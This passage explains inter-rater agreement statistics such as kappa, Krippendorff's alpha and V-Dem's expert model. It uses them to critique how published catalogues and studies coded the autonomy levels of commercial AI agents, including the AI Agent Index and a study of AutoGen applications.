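where the penalty depends on how far apart the two levels are. With linear weights the penalty is the distance in levels, and with quadratic weights it is the distance squared. Disagreeing by four levels therefore costs four times as much as disagreeing by one under linear weights, and sixteen times as much under quadratic weights.

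Suppose two coders rate ten agents, and each uses every level from L1 to L5 twice. They agree on eight agents and swap levels on the other two. In one case, one coder rates those two agents L4 and L5, and the other rates them L5 and L4. In the second case, the swapped levels are L1 and L5.

| The two disagreements | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Linear weights | Quadratic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
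| L4 against L5, both ways round | 80% | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| L1 against L5, both ways round | 80% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Unweighted kappa treats a one-level disagreement the same as one that spans nearly the whole scale. Weighted kappa penalizes larger disagreements more, but the weights treat the levels as evenly spaced, which is doubtful for every autonomy scale in use. They can also hide a consistent difference in strictness. If one coder rates eight agents 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the other rates each exactly one level higher, they never agree. Quadratic weighted kappa is still about 0.71, because the coders put the agents in the same order.

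### Three or more coders

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. If n coders rate each item, and nⱼ of them choose category j for a particular item, the agreement on that item is

Pᵢ = Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

which is the share of coder pairs that match. With three coders and two categories, it is 1 when all three agree and 1/3 when they split two to one. Pₒ is the average over all items. Pₑ is the sum of the squared overall shares of the categories, so it pools the coders and ignores their individual habits. Fleiss' kappa takes no account of order and needs the same number of ratings for every item.

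Krippendorff's alpha has neither restriction. Its formula is

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the average difference between scores that coders gave to the same item, and Dₑ is the average difference between two scores drawn from the whole pool, whichever items they belong to. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference. It can be 0 or 1 for unordered categories, or something that grows with distance for ordered levels. Alpha works for any number of coders and can cope with gaps, which is useful when a coder finds too little documentation to assign a level.

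When two coders rate every item using unordered categories, alpha and Cohen's kappa are close but not identical, because alpha pools the coders' ratings to estimate chance agreement and corrects for small samples. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these statistics, describes them as equivalent in this case. For the 15/1 split above, alpha is about 0.24 and kappa about 0.22.

| Statistic | Number of coders | Scale | Allows gaps |
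|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two, or an average over pairs | Unordered | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Exactly two | Unordered | No |
| Weighted kappa | Exactly two | Ordered | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any fixed number per item | Unordered | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Any | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 and AC2 | Two or more | Unordered (AC1), ordered (AC2) | Yes |

For three coders using levels L1 to L5, alpha is the natural choice, with larger gaps between levels counted as larger disagreements. Scores that are ranges, such as L1 to L4, are harder to handle. Menzner and Leidner's method would treat a range as five separate yes-or-no answers, one for each level. This loses the order of the levels, because L4 against L5 and L1 against L5 would each count as two mismatches out of five. Calculating separate alphas for the bottom and top of the range would preserve the order.

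### "Moderate", "substantial" and other labels

Papers often describe a coefficient in words, usually those from a 1977 article by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch. They called values up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch described these divisions as arbitrary and did not base them on the consequences of coding errors, so a level of agreement that is good enough for tracking a market may be too low for deciding which companies have legal duties.

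Other conventions are stricter. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for rating how well developers have engineered an AI agent, labels a rating experimental if its alpha is below 0.667, which the paper describes as a conventional cut-off. An alpha of 0.64 that one reader would call "substantial" could therefore be unreliable by another reader's standard.

The choice of statistic can change the label too. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* describes two clinicians whose agreement on diagnosing a personality disorder was moderate according to kappa (0.565) and substantial according to AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against using Landis and Koch's labels for AC1 because kappa and AC1 are not comparable, but *AnyGroundBench* (2026), a test for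 video models, does so. Readers would do better to look at the coefficient, the raw agreement and the uncertainty than at the label.

### Ten systems and three coders

Studies of AI agents tend to be small, so the uncertainty in their agreement estimates is large. Suppose three coders judge whether ten systems have high autonomy. They agree unanimously on seven and split two to one on the other three. The observed agreement, Pₒ, is (7 × 1 + 3 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.80. If half of all the answers are "high", the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.50 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.60.

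Three disagreements in ten systems are weak evidence of how often these coders disagree in general. The 95% confidence interval for the true disagreement rate is about 7% to 65%. If the answers are still balanced, kappa equals 1 minus four thirds of that rate, so its interval is about 0.13 to 0.91, which ranges from "slight" to "almost perfect" agreement. If the coders had rated 100 systems and disagreed on 30, the interval for kappa would be about 0.47 to 0.72.

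Adding more systems would help more than adding a fourth coder, who would only rate the same ten products. Even if those ten are the whole market, the results need to generalize beyond them, because coders will want to apply the rubric to next year's products.

Even with 40 items, an estimate of agreement is very uncertain. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), two coders sorted 40 articles into two categories and agreed on 75% of them. Kappa was 0.47, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.73.

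### Independent coding and review

All these coefficients assume that the coders worked independently. They can train together and share a rubric, but each must choose a score without seeing anyone else's. Klaus Krippendorff writes in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) that reliability data duplicate the process that generated the original data.

In review, unlike double coding, a second person reads the first coder's answer and changes it if it looks wrong. This takes less work than double coding, and the AI Agent Index used a form of it. Review can improve a dataset by catching mistakes, but the share of answers the reviewer leaves unchanged does not measure reliability.

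The main reason is that a reviewer only has to decide whether L3 is defensible, whereas an independent coder has to decide which level fits best. If the rubric is ambiguous enough that both L3 and L4 are defensible, the reviewer will accept whichever one the first coder chose. Review therefore hides the disagreements caused by an ambiguous rubric, which are the ones a reliability study most needs to find. The reviewer may also look only at the pages the first coder cited, and so miss the same permission setting.

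Suppose two coders would agree on 70% of products if they worked independently. If one of them instead reviews the other's scores and changes only half of those they would have scored differently, the recorded agreement rises to 85%. If both coders use each of five levels equally often, kappa rises from about 0.63 to 0.81, even though neither coder understands the rubric any better.

Agreement measured after a discussion has a similar flaw, because coders who talk until they agree will reach 100%. The two annotators in *Move Fast and Mend Things* avoided this by working separately and calculating agreement before they resolved their differences. When language models are the coders, they may not be independent of one another either. Naik and colleagues used judges from a single model family, and they treat agreement between those judges as evidence of consistency, not as a substitute for agreement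 with human raters.

### Consensus and averaging

After measuring disagreement, researchers still need to settle on one score for each product. Discussion works well when one coder overlooked something, such as a help page about automatic approval. It works less well when both coders have read everything but interpret the rubric differently, because the more senior or stubborn one may get their way. The published score then looks as certain as one that everybody agreed on from the start. Keeping the original scores in the dataset takes little effort and lets readers see which products were hard to rate.

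Averaging coders' ratings reduces random error and avoids the need to argue over disagreements. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha for a single annotator's grade was 0.57, but the reliability of the panel's average grade was 0.80. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts this kind of gain. If a single rating has reliability ρ, the mean of k ratings has reliability kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so averaging three ratings with reliability 0.57 would give a reliability of about 0.80.

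The formula assumes that the coders' errors are unrelated, so averaging does not remove errors that coders share because they read the same misleading page. Averages are also unfair when different coders rate different products, because a product rated by two strict coders will look less autonomous than an identical one rated by two lenient coders.

### How V-Dem adjusts for strict and lenient experts

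The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg, has dealt with this problem on a much larger scale. It uses over 4,200 experts to rate political institutions around the world, usually with about five experts for each country and year. For example, they rate how free a country was from political killings on a scale from 0 (systematic killings) to 4 (none). The experts work independently, and governments often hide the evidence.

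The levels in between have labels such as "somewhat respected" and "mostly respected". Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026) write in *The V–Dem Measurement Model* that "Mary's 'somewhat' may be Bob's 'mostly'". They consider plain averages inappropriate when strong evidence shows that experts apply the scale differently, and use a statistical model instead.

The model assumes that every country and year has a true position z on a continuous scale. An expert perceives z plus a random error whose typical size, σ, is specific to that expert. The expert also has personal cut-offs, τ₁, τ₂ and so on, which separate one level from the next. The probability that the expert chooses level k is

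F((τₖ − z) / σ) − F((τₖ₋₁ − z) / σ)

where F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, typically the normal curve. The cut-offs capture strictness and σ captures unreliability.

The same model could describe coders of AI agents. Suppose an agent's true autonomy is 0.4 and two coders both have σ = 0.5. The lenient coder's cut-off between L3 and L4 is 0, and the strict coder's is 0.8. The lenient coder will rate the agent L4 or higher 79% of the time, and the strict coder 21% of the time. Their ratings will fall on opposite sides of that boundary about two thirds of the time, even though they perceive the agent equally well. Given their cut-offs, the model could treat an L3 from the strict coder and an L4 from the lenient one as compatible.

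The cut-offs are hard to learn because if one expert rates only Norway and another rates only Cambodia, a low score for Cambodia could mean that the country is worse or that its expert is stricter. V-Dem therefore asks some experts to rate a second country over a long period, and others to rate several countries for a single year. Since 2016 it has also used anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary countries that every expert can rate without special knowledge. V-Dem writes them to fall near the boundaries between levels, where ratings reveal the most about an expert's cut-offs. When experts disagree about how to order the vignettes, V-Dem replaces those vignettes, as it did with about 20% in 2018.

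The model then estimates everything together, giving more weight to experts whose ratings closely track the estimated positions and less to those whose ratings look like noise. V-Dem publishes each estimate with an interval that contains 68% of the probability.

Pemstein and colleagues illustrate the benefit of their model with political killings in the Netherlands. With plain averages, the confidence intervals for the Nazi occupation overlapped with those for every other period. The model clearly separated the occupation from the years before and after. But an early version also lowered the country's score for 2013 and 2014, the only period when all the experts agreed there were no political killings. The model had too little information to compare the Netherlands with other countries, so it pulled the score towards the world average. Pemstein and colleagues fixed this by making the model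 start from the experts' average rating, so the averages they had criticized still influence the results.

V-Dem counts a stretch in which no expert changes their rating as one observation. Experts often give one score to a whole stable period, so treating each year as a separate case would count the same agreement many times and overstate their reliability. A catalogue of AI agents would face the same issue if it scored five versions of a product whose permissions had not changed.

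The model cannot detect a mistake that all the experts share, because it is built on the assumption that they are right on average after adjusting for their cut-offs. Such mistakes are hard to check for because, according to Seraphine Maerz, a political scientist at the University of Melbourne, V-Dem's experts do not record the factual basis for their scores. She proposes having a language model gather background information, with references, for the experts to verify.

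Small studies of AI agents have too little data for the full model. With ten systems, three coders and five levels, there are 30 ratings from which to estimate 25 unknowns: ten positions, twelve cut-offs and three error sizes. The results would therefore depend heavily on the starting assumptions. Vignettes would still be useful without the model. Every coder could first rate Feng and colleagues' five sketches of the same research agent at different levels of autonomy, with the labels removed. A coder who puts the L4 sketch at L3 is probably stricter than the rubric intends, and the team can discuss the boundary before that coder rates real products.

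## The AI Agent Index, a catalogue coded from public documents

*The AI Agent Index* is a public catalogue in which a team of academics records what companies have disclosed about the AI agents on the market, including how autonomous each one is. Only the second of its two editions uses the L1 to L5 scale.

For the 2024 edition, the team searched the web, academic papers, benchmark leaderboards and existing lists between August 2024 and January 2025. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that 67 systems met its criteria, which were based on Chan and colleagues' four characteristics of agency. Most of the 67 specialized in software engineering or in operating a computer. The team recorded each system's components, uses and risk management. Versions of the same system shared one entry, even if they ran on different models. The edition describes the market as of 31 December 2024,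 about six months before Feng and colleagues published their scale.

For the 2025 edition, Staufer and colleagues studied fewer products in more depth. They kept only 9 of the old fields unchanged, reworked others into 16 fields, added 16 new ones and dropped 8. The two editions share no autonomy scale, so comparing them cannot show whether agents have become more autonomous, although the website lists rising autonomy levels among its key findings. Newer products in the 2025 edition may have higher autonomy levels than older ones, but the annotators rated every product as it stood in December 2025, and older products had gained features since launch.

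The AI Agent Index seems to have no 2026 edition yet. On 26 August 2026 its website still offered the 2025 edition, which covers 30 products. The team accepts corrections through an online form, but no corrected edition seems to have replaced the original. The ratings therefore describe the products as they were on 31 December 2025, and some have changed a good deal since. Claude Code, for example, has a new default mode.

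### From 95 candidates to 30 products

Staufer and colleagues began by asking AI research tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to name significant agents. They compared the resulting 95 candidates with the 2024 edition and two other lists, and consulted two experts on the Chinese market. The three companies whose tools they used made 10 of the 30 products in the final catalogue, though companies of that size would probably appear on any such list.

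A candidate had to meet four conditions for agency:

| Property | What the product must do | Working rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Make consequential decisions without continuous input from the user | At least L2 |
| Goal complexity | Pursue a high-level objective by planning and using subgoals | At least three tool calls by itself, from a task without step-by-step instructions |
| Environmental interaction | Change its surroundings through tools | Write access to a computer and a choice of tools |
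| Generality | Handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks | No numerical rule |

The product also had to meet at least one of three criteria for importance: its search terms attracted 10,000 searches or its code had 20,000 stars on GitHub; its developer was worth at least $1 billion; or its developer belonged to certain industry bodies or had signed certain safety commitments. It also had to be publicly available, usable without software engineering skills, and general-purpose.

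The last condition excludes agents that work in a single domain. Claude Code qualifies despite its name because it can do other kinds of work by writing code. Devin and the AI Scientist, which Feng and colleagues give as their examples of L4 and L5, were candidates but are not in the catalogue, probably because of this condition. Including them would have let people learning to use the scale compare the annotators' reading of the top two levels with Feng and colleagues' own.

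A bigger problem is that the autonomy threshold combines two descriptions that don't match. Staufer and colleagues quote Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's description of A.3, in which the system does most tasks independently but needs the principal for critical decisions, and equate it with L2. But at L2 the user and the agent share the planning and the work. A user who is needed only for critical decisions is closer to L4, like the customer who approves a booking before the travel agent pays. Screening products by the A.3 description would therefore reject some that qualify under the L2 description. The paper does not report how many candidates failed on autonomy, so it is hard to tell whether this affected the final list.

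The annotators assigned a level to only one of the four properties, autonomy. Its field is titled "Autonomy level and planning depth", but they had no scale for planning depth. They described action scope in words. The *Claude Code* entry lists the file system, shell commands and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the *Codex* entry lists almost the same. MCP is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools, and 20 of the 30 products support it. Because users can keep connecting tools, a list of built-in actions doesn't cover everything these products can do.

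Anyone ranking the products on action scope or goal complexity will therefore have to write a rubric and go back to the sources. Staufer and colleagues describe browser agents and deployed enterprise agents as the "most agentic" because they reach autonomy level L5, but that ranking is based only on autonomy.

### How the annotators worked

Seven of the nine authors coded the products. There were 45 fields for each of 30 products, or 1,350 in all. The team used four of the 45 for screening, such as search volume, and others record simple facts such as the product's name and website. Five concern autonomy and control: the autonomy level, which actions need approval, how users can monitor the agent, how they can stop it, and what usage statistics they can see.

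The annotators first did calibration exercises, and the team revised the instructions as problems came up. The paper reports no results from these exercises, so readers cannot tell which instructions caused trouble or whether the revisions helped.

The final instructions told annotators to record concrete findings rather than interpretations and to cite a source for every field. They could use official documentation, company blogs, help pages, security documents and demonstration videos. Unlike Cihon and colleagues, they did not read the code of open-source agents and relied on the documentation. The team archived the cited web pages, so others can check an annotation against the page the annotator saw.

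The coding instructions briefly described each of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels but left out most of the controls that a product at each level must have. This makes coding quicker but can change the result. For example, Feng and colleagues require an emergency off switch at L5. HubSpot's Breeze gets L5 once a customer has deployed an agent that starts automatically, yet it is one of four products for which Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop the agent. A coder who followed the original rubric strictly could not have given Breeze L5 from the documents, and no other level would have fit.

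The annotators ran no experiments. Where possible, they created accounts and tried demonstrations, but only to look at the interface. Looking at an interface is difficult to separate from experimenting with the system. In the AI Agent Index's entry for *Comet*, a web browser with a built-in agent, the annotator could not decide between L4 and L5 because they had not "run into scenarios where it asks for user approval". They would presumably have chosen L4 if they had seen it ask before a payment. The rating therefore depended partly on what one person came across, and the entry does not record which tasks they tried or watched.

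Another annotator then reviewed every annotation, and the team discussed the fields where the two disagreed. The reviewer was judging an existing answer, although Staufer and colleagues call this review independent.

The next check used GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, with access to web search. For each field, the researchers gave the model the instructions, the existing annotation and a list of known sources, and asked it to find primary sources about the product. In a second call, the model turned the findings into a proposed annotation, with a confidence rating of high, medium or low and a note of any discrepancy. An annotator checked the sources, compared the proposal with the original annotation and decided whether to change it.

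Showing GPT-5.2 the existing annotations makes sense for catching factual errors, since the model can search for evidence against a specific claim. But this made it a second reviewer rather than an independent coder. To test reliability, the team could have asked the model to assign autonomy levels without seeing the existing ones, then compared the two sets. The paper does not report how often the model disagreed with the humans or how many annotations changed as a result.

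Last, the team gave the developers four weeks to send corrections.

### Why each coder took fields and not products

Staufer and colleagues gave each expert a category of fields to code across the whole catalogue ("specific fields rather than specific agents", in the conference version) to keep the coding consistent. This also let the experts work on the subjects they knew best.

Having one annotator code a field for every product is a good way to compare products, because no field is split between a strict annotator and a lenient one. If a strict annotator codes autonomy for all 30 products, every level may be too low, but the order should be about right. Coding one field at a time may also keep an annotator's general impression of a product from influencing every answer about it.

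The drawback is that nobody can tell how strict that annotator was. The catalogue has only one rating per product, whereas V-Dem has several experts rate each country, so there are no other ratings to compare the annotator's with. If the annotator always chose L4 where most people would choose L3, the ratings would still look consistent, but the statement that browser agents operate at L4 to L5 would be wrong by a level.

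The division by field had at least one exception. According to the contribution statement, Yawen Duan, who works at Concordia AI in China, led the annotations for Chinese agents, which was sensible because much of the documentation is in Mandarin. The paper does not say who chose which autonomy levels, but if Duan chose them for the Chinese agents, a difference in levels between those agents and the others could partly be a difference between annotators.

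One of the seven annotators was Kevin Feng, the first author of the L1 to L5 scale. His involvement probably brought the levels closer to what the scale's creators meant, particularly if he coded the autonomy field or trained the person who did. But it makes the catalogue less useful as evidence of how the scale would be applied by raters who cannot ask him what "consultant" means in unclear cases.

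### Autonomy by type of product

Staufer and colleagues sort the products into 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, on which businesses build agents for their own workflows. They report these levels:

| Type | Autonomy |
|---|---|
| Chat applications | L1 to L3 |
| Browser agents | L4 to L5 |
| Enterprise agents, during design | L1 to L2 |
| Enterprise agents, once deployed | L3 to L5 |

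A chat application usually carries out one set of actions and then waits for the next message. A browser agent keeps going until it finishes, with little chance for the user to step in. An enterprise agent may start when an email arrives or a database changes, and nobody needs to be watching.

The two enterprise rows describe different things, so combining them into a single range of L1 to L5 would be a mistake. The L1 to L2 row describes how much the platform's AI helps a person build an agent, and 8 of the 13 platforms offer such help. The L3 to L5 row describes the autonomy of the agent that the person builds.

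The pattern is plausible but fits the individual entries only loosely. The paper gives Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT as examples of chat applications that take turns with the user. But Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent are also chat applications, and both reach L4. The "deep research" functions in ordinary chat products go up to L5.

The evidence for browser agents is thinner. The paper names two of the five browser agents, Comet and Browser Use, as giving users no way to get involved while they work. But the *AI Agent Index* website lists Browser Use as an enterprise product. The website does list Opera Neon as a browser agent, but its *Opera Neon* entry rates the product only L3 because it asks the user for feedback. At least one of the five browser agents is therefore below the level reported for the group.

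Staufer and colleagues name six of the 13 enterprise platforms as having deployed agents that often run at L3 to L5 without human involvement. HubSpot's Breeze reaches L3 during design, one level above the reported range. These cases do not refute the general pattern, but they show that a product's type is not a reliable guide to its level.

The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page for the 2025 edition also lists 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy", of which four disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself. The page gives no cutoff for "frontier". The cutoff does not appear to be L4, because Codex is one of the four and is rated no higher than L3. If it is L3, most of the catalogue should qualify, based on the levels reported for each type of agent. Until the team explains the figure, it is safer not to use 13 as a count of highly autonomous agents.

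### What a range does to comparison

Staufer and colleagues note that most agents operate across a range of levels. Claude Code ranges from L1 in plan mode to L4 with automatic approval, and the index lists ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4. The annotators' explanations show that the ranges don't all mean the same thing.

| Product | Level | What the range or level is based on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | L1 to L4 | The user can choose different modes |
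| Codex | L1 to L3 | Many tasks are narrow, and the user plans the more complex ones over several turns |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2 to L4 | The user can take over (L2), and the agent can ask for feedback (L3) or sometimes continue without it (L4) |
| Comet | L4 to L5 | The annotator was unsure which level applied |
| Opera Neon | L3 | The agent asks the user for feedback |

Claude Code's range covers its different settings, so a user who knows which mode is on can narrow it down. ChatGPT Agent can move between its three levels during a single task, and no setting would tell the user which to expect. Comet's range reflects the annotator's uncertainty. The product might always operate at L4, in which case more evidence would narrow its range to one level, but more evidence would not narrow Claude Code's. Recording these five values only as lows and highs loses this distinction.

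The ranges also make it hard to say which product is more autonomous. One product is clearly above another only if its lowest level is higher than the other's highest. Only two of the ten pairs among these five products meet this condition, with Comet above both Codex and Opera Neon. Claude Code's range overlaps with all four of the others, so it isn't clearly above or below any of them.

A reader could instead compare the highest levels. Comet would then rank first, Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent would tie for second, and Codex and Opera Neon would tie for last. If the reader compares the lowest levels, Opera Neon moves up to second and Claude Code drops into a tie with Codex for last. The highest levels are more useful to someone worried about the most a product could do unsupervised, and the lowest levels to someone who wants to know how much control a careful user can keep.

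The width of a range also depends on how the catalogue divides products into entries. Staufer and colleagues describe the ChatGPT interface, where people use ChatGPT Agent, as spanning L1 to L4. The catalogue gives ChatGPT Agent its own entry, so the agent's range excludes the L1 chat. Claude Code's plan mode and automatic approval share one entry. If the team had split them in the same way, the same software would have received two narrower ratings.

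Claude Code and Codex are the most useful pair to compare because they are so similar. Both are coding agents that people run from a terminal, and both have settings that reduce the number of approvals. Yet Claude Code's rating reaches L4, while Codex's stops at L3. One reason the annotator gives for rating Codex lower is that it always returns to the user for further instructions, but Claude Code also does this when it finishes a task. According to OpenAI documentation quoted in the AI Agent Index, when Codex works in a folder the user trusts, it interrupts only when it needs to leave the workspace or rerun something outside the sandbox, a restricted area where it can work safely. This sounds much like the catalogue's own description of L4, an agent that contacts the user only when it meets a blocker.

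The difference could still be real. Codex may have left more of the planning to the user in late 2025, or the annotator may have seen something in the two interfaces that isn't in the short explanations. But another coder could easily give both products L1 to L4 from the same entries, and a second coder should check any one-level gap between two such similar products.

### Four agent-specific system cards, or two

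Staufer and colleagues are inconsistent in coding even a fairly concrete fact, which is whether an agent has its own system card. In their findings, they list four agents that do: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. In their case study of ChatGPT Agent, they describe it as one of only two, alongside Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

In the AI Agent Index, ChatGPT Agent has its own system card, but it is less clear whether Codex and Claude Code do. The Codex entry cites an addendum to a system card, which covers risks such as cyberattacks and data destruction, and this counts if an addendum is a system card. The Claude Code entry cites the system card for its underlying model, Opus 4.5. That card has a section on agentic misuse and a test of tool use, but it isn't specific to Claude Code. Annotators were told to exclude evaluations of the model alone unless these were "properly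 contextualized", so it is debatable whether the Opus 4.5 card counts.

None of the 30 entries is named Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. It may be part of one of the Gemini entries, but a reader who counts cards from the list of products will not find it. The count among the named entries is therefore one, two or three, depending on whether the reader accepts the addendum and the model's card.

The number of system cards matters little for autonomy, but careful people working on the same paper, with the sources in front of them, used two definitions without noticing. Whether a product has its own system card is a much easier question than whether its user is a consultant or an approver.

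### The 37 discrepancies

Staufer and colleagues resolved discrepancies in 37 of 1,350 fields (2.7%) through discussion. This is the only figure they report on consistency, and a reader might take it to mean that the annotators agreed 97.3% of the time. They report no kappa, alpha or other chance-corrected coefficient.

The figure cannot measure reliability, because it comes from review. It is also unclear what counted as a discrepancy. Most fields contain free text, averaging 14 words when not empty, and two people can describe the same approval setting in different words without disagreeing. A reviewer may also have fixed small mistakes without discussion, and these would not be counted in the 37.

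Even as a record of the review, the total of 37 discrepancies is almost no guide to how often reviewers questioned the autonomy levels. Each of the 30 products has one autonomy level, so these account for 30 of the 1,350 fields, or 2.2%. If the discrepancies were spread evenly, fewer than one would concern an autonomy level, but there is no reason to expect an even spread. Reviewers will hardly ever dispute a product's name, its website or where its developer is incorporated, and they have far more to dispute in a judgment about the user's role. The total is compatible with reviewers questioning none of the autonomy levels or all 30.

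Ranges also make discrepancies less likely. A reviewer who thinks Claude Code is L3 and one who thinks it is L2 both have no reason to object to a range of L1 to L4. They would object only if they thought the product could reach L5 or that the range was too wide. The count of discrepancies can therefore miss cases where two people hold quite different views of a product.

The team could improve on this with the data it already has, by publishing how many of the 37 discrepancies fell in each field. Two outside coders could do more, because the sources are archived. Each could code the autonomy level of all 30 products from the same pages, without seeing the published levels. They would need a stricter format than the original, with separate columns for the lowest level, the highest level and the reason for the range, to distinguish ranges that reflect uncertainty from those that reflect different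 settings.

If the two coders rated 30 products and agreed on the highest level for 24 of them, the observed agreement would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 61% to 92%. That interval is wide, but the current figure is consistent with any rate of agreement from 0% to 100%.

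## Studies in which several people coded the same items

No published study appears to have had several people independently rate the autonomy of the same commercial AI agents and reported how often they agreed. A second annotator for the catalogue by Staufer and colleagues reviewed existing answers instead of producing new ones. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) records action scope and human checkpoints for 63 sources, 46 of them research papers, and describes the work of one primary coder. A second coder could easily have disagreed with some answers, such as whether a safeguard is "partial" (the source shows a mechanism but leaves its function vague) or "unclear" (the source doesn't support a stronger inference).

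The closest evidence comes from studies in which people coded open-source applications, research agents, work tasks or survey answers. Agreement between coders ranged from 50% (raw agreement) to an alpha of 0.93, and much of the difference comes from what the coders had to decide.

### Ten applications scored from source code

Cihon and colleagues came closest to testing product ratings. Three researchers scored ten applications built with AutoGen. Five were the AutoGen-dependent projects with the most GitHub stars, and the other five were projects they considered especially significant, such as AutoGen Studio.

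The rubric has five attributes. Actions and environment describe the impact an application could have, while orchestration, human in the loop and observability describe how well people can oversee it.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Preconfigured tools for specific actions | Runs code, so it can take arbitrary actions |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Runs in a Docker container | Reaches both the internet and the machine it runs on |
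| Orchestration | Agents interact in a predetermined way | Interaction is flexible but finite | Interaction has no set end |
| Human in the loop | Agents always consult the user | Agents consult the user about when to stop | Agents never consult the user |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | Logs | No logs |

A Docker container is a closed-off environment that keeps a program from directly changing the machine it runs on, but the program can still reach the internet by default.

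To apply the rubric, the researchers looked for particular settings in the code, which they call code flags.

| Attribute | What to look for | Lower | Middle | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | `code_execution_config` | False | False, with a system message containing "execute the function" | Not set to False |
| Environment | `use_docker` and `browser_config` | Docker on, browser not configured | Docker on, browser configured | Docker off |
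| Orchestration | `max_rounds` or `max_consecutive_auto_reply` | 1 or less, or never called | More than 1 | Not set |
| Human in the loop | `human_input_mode` | ALWAYS | TERMINATE, or a mixture | NEVER |
| Observability | Logging, display and reply functions | A display is configured | Caching, logging or tracing | Nothing similar |

The flags replace many judgments with a search, but raters can still disagree. For actions and orchestration, an application gets the top score when a setting is missing, so a rater who overlooks the line that turns code execution off will score the application too high. The flag for the middle level of actions depends on a particular phrase in a system message. If a developer gave the agents tools in another way, the application could fit the rubric's description of that level without triggering the flag.

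The consensus scores don't always follow the flags either. Dream Team, which develops software, and GraphRAG, which answers questions from data, each have one sub-agent that involves a human and others that run without one. Under the flags, such a mixture gets the middle level, but the consensus score is the higher level for Dream Team and the lower one for GraphRAG. Cihon and colleagues mention that the human can be a fallback or the main source of input, which might explain the difference, but neither the rubric nor the flags include that distinction.

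### Agreement on each attribute

Fleiss' kappa was 0.64 across all attributes, which Cihon and colleagues call substantial agreement. By attribute, it was 0.67 for orchestration, 0.65 for human in the loop, 0.60 for environment, 0.47 for observability and 0.30 for actions.

They attribute the three lowest values to what the code leaves open. A developer can write custom tools or add another framework, so AutoGen's own settings may not show everything an application can do. For observability, the raters had trouble distinguishing debugging logs from information that lets a user understand what the system is doing. For environment, an application that looks confined might still reach other systems by sending them requests.

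The direction of the observability scale may also have caused confusion. More observability means less autonomy, so an application with a good dashboard gets a lower score. Cihon and colleagues write that no application received "lower scores" on observability, but their results table puts five of the ten in the lower row. They probably meant that no application had poor observability, since the row for applications without logs is empty. A rater could make the same mistake when scoring.

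The overall kappa of 0.64 is higher than the average of the five separate values, 0.54. Pooling all the scores before calculating kappa would produce this kind of difference, because the pooled kappa also counts agreement that comes from knowing how the attributes differ from one another. Three raters who never opened the code could guess using only the rate at which each level occurs for each attribute. Their expected kappa would be 0 for every attribute but about 0.24 for the pooled scores, because they would all usually choose the top level for actions and never choose it for observability. The separate values are a better guide to whether people can tell one application from another.

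### Why kappa is so low for actions

Kappa for actions may be low because the consensus rating was the top level for eight of the ten applications, and kappa tends to be low when one answer is this common. The raters did not necessarily disagree more often about actions.

Raw agreement would help settle the matter. Cihon and colleagues refer readers to an appendix for further agreement measures, but the appendix contains only the code flags and a comparison of older autonomy scales. Readers can estimate raw agreement from the consensus scores by assuming that the three raters used each level as often as the consensus did.

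For actions, two applications are at the middle level and eight at the higher one in the consensus ratings, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68. A kappa of 0.30 implies raw agreement of 0.68 + 0.30 × 0.32, or about 78%. For orchestration, the levels contain two, five and three applications, so chance agreement is 0.38 and a kappa of 0.67 implies raw agreement of about 80%. The table gives the same calculation for all five attributes.

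| Attribute | Consensus: lower / middle / higher | Fleiss' kappa | Agreement expected by chance | Estimated raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | 2 / 1 / 7 | 0.65 | 54% | 84% |
| Environment | 1 / 2 / 7 | 0.60 | 54% | 82% |
| Orchestration | 2 / 5 / 3 | 0.67 | 38% | 80% |
| Actions | 0 / 2 / 8 | 0.30 | 68% | 78% |
| Observability | 5 / 5 / 0 | 0.47 | 50% | 74% |

These percentages are approximations, because the raters' own scores may have been spread differently from the consensus. If the raters had chosen the top level for actions 70% of the time and the middle level 30%, the estimate for actions would drop from 78% to 71%. Still, they may well have disagreed about equally often on actions and orchestration, with most of the gap between 0.30 and 0.67 coming from prevalence.

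The same number of disagreements can produce both published kappa values. Suppose that on each attribute the raters were unanimous about seven applications and split two to one on the other three. For actions, suppose all seven unanimous scores were "higher". On two of the split applications, two raters chose "middle" and one chose "higher", and on the third, two chose "higher" and one chose "lower". Kappa would then be 0.30. For orchestration, suppose the unanimous scores were "lower" for two applications, "middle" for four and "higher" for one. On two of the split applications, two raters chose "higher" and one chose "middle", and on the third, two chose "middle" and one chose "higher". Kappa would then be 0.67. For both attributes, the majority scores would match the consensus. The paper doesn't give the raters' individual scores, so readers can't tell whether they scored the applications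 this way.

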